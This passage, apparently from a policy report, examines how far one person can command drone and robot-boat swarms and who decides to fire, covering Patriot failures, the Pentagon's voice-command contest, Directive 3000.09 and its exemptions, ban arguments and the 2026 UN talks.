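Freedberg took one proposed remedy, better training, from John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system for 35 years and wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley argued that more automation calls for more expertise, because people can step in usefully only if they understand what the system is doing. With a poorly trained crew, he wrote, the Patriot is "a de facto fully automated system." The Army had increased its training since 2003, but Hawley didn't think it had done enough.

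The other remedy is to design the machine and the person's job together. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran an automated-helicopter project at Sikorsky, told Freedberg that the computer should watch while the pilot flies, offer to take over some tasks if the pilot is overloaded, and return them only when the pilot is ready. It should never simply switch on or off. Matt Johnson, a Navy pilot turned AI researcher, called this an "interdependent" system. Cherepinsky was describing his own company's product, and the plan works only if the computer can tell when the pilot is ready and the problem can wait until then.

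### What carries over to swarms

The misunderstanding behind the second Patriot shootdown has a close parallel in OFFSET. During one shift, the Raytheon commander had to launch only simulated drones because a real one could have endangered the safety crew. The automatic selection didn't distinguish between real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick the simulated ones by hand. This commander knew the software well enough to see the danger, but by Hawley's argument, someone with less training might have missed it, which is another reason to treat the OFFSET results as a best case.

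The problem of sudden emergencies applies less to small drones. An airliner's crew has to take control immediately, while a small drone in trouble can often hover, land or fly home. OFFSET's drones returned to the launch area on their own when their batteries ran low. If a swarm can tolerate losing a few members, most individual failures don't require a person to take over.

Failures with a common cause are much harder to deal with. On the windy day after the visitors left, some of the older OFFSET drones began falling out of the sky. The commander had temporarily lost the swarm's position data and could not give orders, while teammates were asking for the drones to come back. Jamming could put a commander in combat in the same position. If the ten patrol drones in the earlier example all needed help at once, the last would wait four and a half minutes for its 30 seconds of attention. Adding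 drones makes that wait longer, even if one person can manage them comfortably on a normal day. A swarm therefore needs a safe response that doesn't depend on its commander, and that response will depend on whether the drones carry cameras or bombs.

### Crews in Ukraine and the voice-command contest

Ukrainian crews work with far fewer drones than OFFSET did. A typical group of three drones using Swarmer's software reportedly needs a crew of three (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. That is a big saving for a country short of soldiers, but the crew still has one person for each drone.

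The Pentagon wants one person to supervise many more drones, without the virtual-reality headset. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for groups of machines. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) described the contest as a sign that the military was looking beyond buying robots in bulk to the harder problem of commanding them.

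The software should let someone without special training give orders in plain English. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" as an example. Speech leaves a soldier's hands and eyes free, but the software has to understand it over the noise of battle. It also has to turn a short order into a plan for different kinds of vehicle and adapt that plan without constantly querying the soldier.

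Voice commands may raise fan-out less than the Pentagon hopes. Suppose each patrol drone needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, 20 to work out what is happening and ten to enter an order. If speaking the order takes two seconds, fan-out rises only from ten to about 13. To raise it much more, the software would also have to help the operator understand the situation.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI joined two defense companies in the contest and that its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions. Google also submitted a successful entry but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

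A Pentagon video of what appeared to be a related test that January shows one lead drone and three attack drones hitting three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that one person had chosen the targets and left the details to the software. One operator was therefore supervising four drones, in a staged attack that lasted seconds. The contest's rules reflect combat more realistically, since they require the software to keep working when communications come and go. The software must also show operators accurately whether they can still reach their machines, "preventing false assumptions of control."

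## Who decides to fire when one person commands a swarm?

After the 2014 test, the Navy promised that a person would always decide whether to fire. Klunder told reporters that there was "always a human in the loop" for choosing a target and, if necessary, destroying it. The Office of Naval Research's press release on the test, *The Future Is Now* (2014), added that a supervising sailor would have to initiate any weapons fire. But ONR had not studied how that would work, so Freedberg tried to deduce it from what the Navy had disclosed.

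### Freedberg's deduction

In Breaking Defense, Freedberg started from Klunder's hope that one sailor would control 10, 20 or 30 boats. A Predator pilot can launch every missile personally because the aircraft carries only a handful. The robot boats had machine guns, which can fire hundreds of unguided bullets a minute, and Freedberg noted that people have trouble aiming even two guns at once. One sailor therefore could not aim every gun and pull every trigger. Freedberg thought the straightforward solution was for the sailor to choose the target and the boats to aim and fire by themselves. The Navy had already divided the steering this way on the James River.

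Freedberg did not report any Navy official confirming this deduction. It is convincing for a fight when many boats fire at once, but if only two of the 30 were ever within range of an enemy, a sailor might still be able to approve each burst. Later practice has tended to match Freedberg's version. In Auterion's staged attack in January 2026, and in Fink and Westlake's account of Ukrainian swarms, a person chose the target and software handled much of the rest.

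The deduction also makes the Navy's promise less reassuring. A sailor who orders "destroy that boat" has chosen the target and initiated the fire, so the Navy keeps its promise even if the software then decides when to fire several thousand bullets.

Scharre, the outside expert in the article, was comfortable with this. He told Freedberg that armed forces already use guided missiles, which are robots that work this way. A fighter pilot locks on to an enemy plane and fires, but "the pilot's not steering the missile." He thinks a person must control the decision about which targets to strike.

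Scharre also argued that software could make shooting safer. It can track every friendly, neutral or unknown vessel and stop firing when one gets too close to the line of fire, while a gunner under stress tends to fix on the biggest threat and lose track of what is beside or behind it. For a rule against shooting in certain directions, he said, a machine would be "infinitely better" than a person. That example favors the machine, because a boat can follow such a rule using only its own position and its gun's direction. Sparing a fishing boat requires recognizing it first, which was the least reliable part of the Navy's tests.

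He cautioned that although people are still far better than machines at sorting out confusing situations, one person might be overwhelmed by a simultaneous attack from several directions, for instance by Iranian Revolutionary Guard boats. Suppose twelve boats approach separately at 40 knots and a sailor needs 15 seconds to judge each one. By the time the sailor has judged the last boat, three minutes have passed and it is two nautical miles closer. Giving the sailor more robots does not shorten this delay, but automating the steering helps, as Scharre pointed out, because it frees people to concentrate on the use of force.

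### What the Pentagon's rules require

Scharre's distinction between choosing a target and hitting it is also central to Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and revised in January 2023. Scharre led the working group that drafted the policy, as his think tank notes in its introduction to his *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they don't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. People often get this wrong. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected a four-star general on the point, along with a 2021 Breaking Defense report that had called a human in the decision "official Defense Department policy."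 (It is unconfirmed whether Freedberg wrote that report.) As recently as April 2026, Annett and Giordano wrote in *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University essay, that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements. The Navy's 2014 promise therefore went further than the policy, and a later admiral could drop it without breaking the directive.

What matters under the directive is who selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although its software may rank those targets and choose the moment to fire. "A particular flotilla of enemy vessels" counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel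 does not. Applied to the robot boats, the definitions would probably work like this:

| The sailor's order | What the software decides | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy that boat | How to aim and when to fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Destroy that flotilla | The same, plus which boat to attack first | Semi-autonomous |
| Destroy any attack boat of that type in the strait | Which vessels are targets | Autonomous |

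Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Freedberg's arrangement would not need that review because it would count as semi-autonomous.

### One order, many targets

The comparison with a guided missile works well for the order "destroy that boat". A missile flies at one target and the attack is usually over within minutes, so little can change after the pilot decides to fire. An order to attack a flotilla could keep a swarm fighting for much longer, and a swarm boat with ammunition left can fire again. In 20 minutes, a boat moving at 30 knots travels ten nautical miles. By then one enemy crew may have surrendered, or the flotilla may have sailed in among fishing boats, so the circumstances in which the sailor chose the target may no longer exist.

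The directive covers this only in general terms. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or request further input. The 2023 revision added geographic area to that requirement, but neither version gives a number of minutes or miles. The missile comparison probably still holds for a swarm if the order expires quickly, covers a small area and applies to vessels the sailor has identified. An open-ended order to clear a strait is more like posting a sentry.

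### When the radio link fails

Freedberg concludes that a jammed robot would have to apply the rules for using force by itself. That could mean that a boat would only finish attacking the vessel its sailor had chosen, or that it would also choose new vessels to attack.

The 2012 directive allowed only the more limited behavior. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost its link, it could attack only targets an operator had already selected. A jammed boat couldn't turn its guns on a second attacker, but it could continue its current attack, and the sailor had no way to call it off.

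That rule is missing from the 2023 text. The omission may not change much, because a weapon that starts picking targets when jammed would count as autonomous and so need the senior review. But the revision also widened the exemptions. Under the 2012 text, supervised autonomous weapons did not need the review if they were defending a staffed base, or the crewed vehicle they were mounted on, against a sudden or massed attack. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered "networked" defense, in which the weapon is away from the base or vehicle it defends. Robot boats escorting a carrier through the Strait of Hormuz, which the Navy simulated in 2014, would probably now qualify.

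Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), which Freedberg may or may not have written, concluded that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could kill people if the system fires by mistake, as the Patriot did in 2003. The directive's text is less clear. It defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and stop it even during a failure, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. A strict reading would rule out a weapon that keeps firing when nobody can reach it.

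Another new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend robot vehicles and vessels, as long as they target equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. The article added that enemy tanks tend to have people inside. Attack boats do too, so weapons aimed at equipment can still kill people.

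The Navy may also be lengthening the communications link that an enemy would try to cut. In the fall of 2025, its air and surface drones launched from a single vessel and sank a retired warship, the USS Simpson. Command centers on shore, not the crew at sea, coordinated the attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026). The abandoned ship could not jam signals, so the test did not show how well shore control would work under attack.

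### Who checks the weapons?

The senior review has almost no public record. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need." An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a given swarm weapon passed the review, received a waiver or never needed either.

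Horowitz said the directive does not require the review for early research, including field experiments, so a test like the one on the James River can go ahead before anyone has settled who fires. He also said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would encourage program managers, because they now knew which criteria they had to meet.

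On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again, within 90 days, and to review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

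Congress may set its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that records show how it selected its targets. For a swarm, those records could be the most useful part, because they would help investigators distinguish what the sailor ordered from what the boats did autonomously. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association called the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

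### The case for a ban

Campaigners think no such revision is enough. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticized the directive for not defining its standard of judgment, for including a waiver, and for failing to curb the spread of these weapons, since it allows sales abroad. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint."

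Accountability is particularly difficult with swarms. If a robot boat sinks a ferry 20 minutes after the sailor commanding it ordered an attack on a flotilla, the sailor, the commander who approved the mission and the engineers who wrote the recognition software could each blame the others. Annett and Giordano, who do not call for a ban, write that as machines become more autonomous, humans exercise their authority more through design and authorization than at the moment of action, and it becomes less clear who is responsible for the result.

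The military reply is mainly about speed, since an operator facing a large salvo of missiles can't pick targets fast enough. It also cites jamming, which would make a weapon useless if it had to wait for permission to fire. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" rather than rule them out by never firing.

This reply is strong for incoming missiles, which carry nobody and leave only seconds to act. It is much weaker for small boats, which are slower, carry people and can look like civilian craft. A rule that let machines choose missiles as targets, but not crewed vessels, would preserve most of the military benefit, though a navy facing dozens of attack boats at once would still object.

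Requiring human approval would not solve the problem either. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, argued in Military Times in March 2026 that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard. His example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often with unexplained errors that its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses and three died. A sailor who had to approve every burst from 30 boats could easily fall into the same habit, which is a reason to prefer fewer, more deliberate decisions about targets.

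### The talks in Geneva

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended on November 21, 2026, with a pledge to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted a binding agreement soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The compromise left open whether the rules will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws found this disappointing but said it "could have been much worse." *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described the effort as having "run aground".

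The negotiators also have to define a lethal autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition. If the negotiators adopt one like the Pentagon's, a sailor who orders 30 robot boats to destroy a flotilla would not be using an autonomous weapon, and the new rules might not apply.
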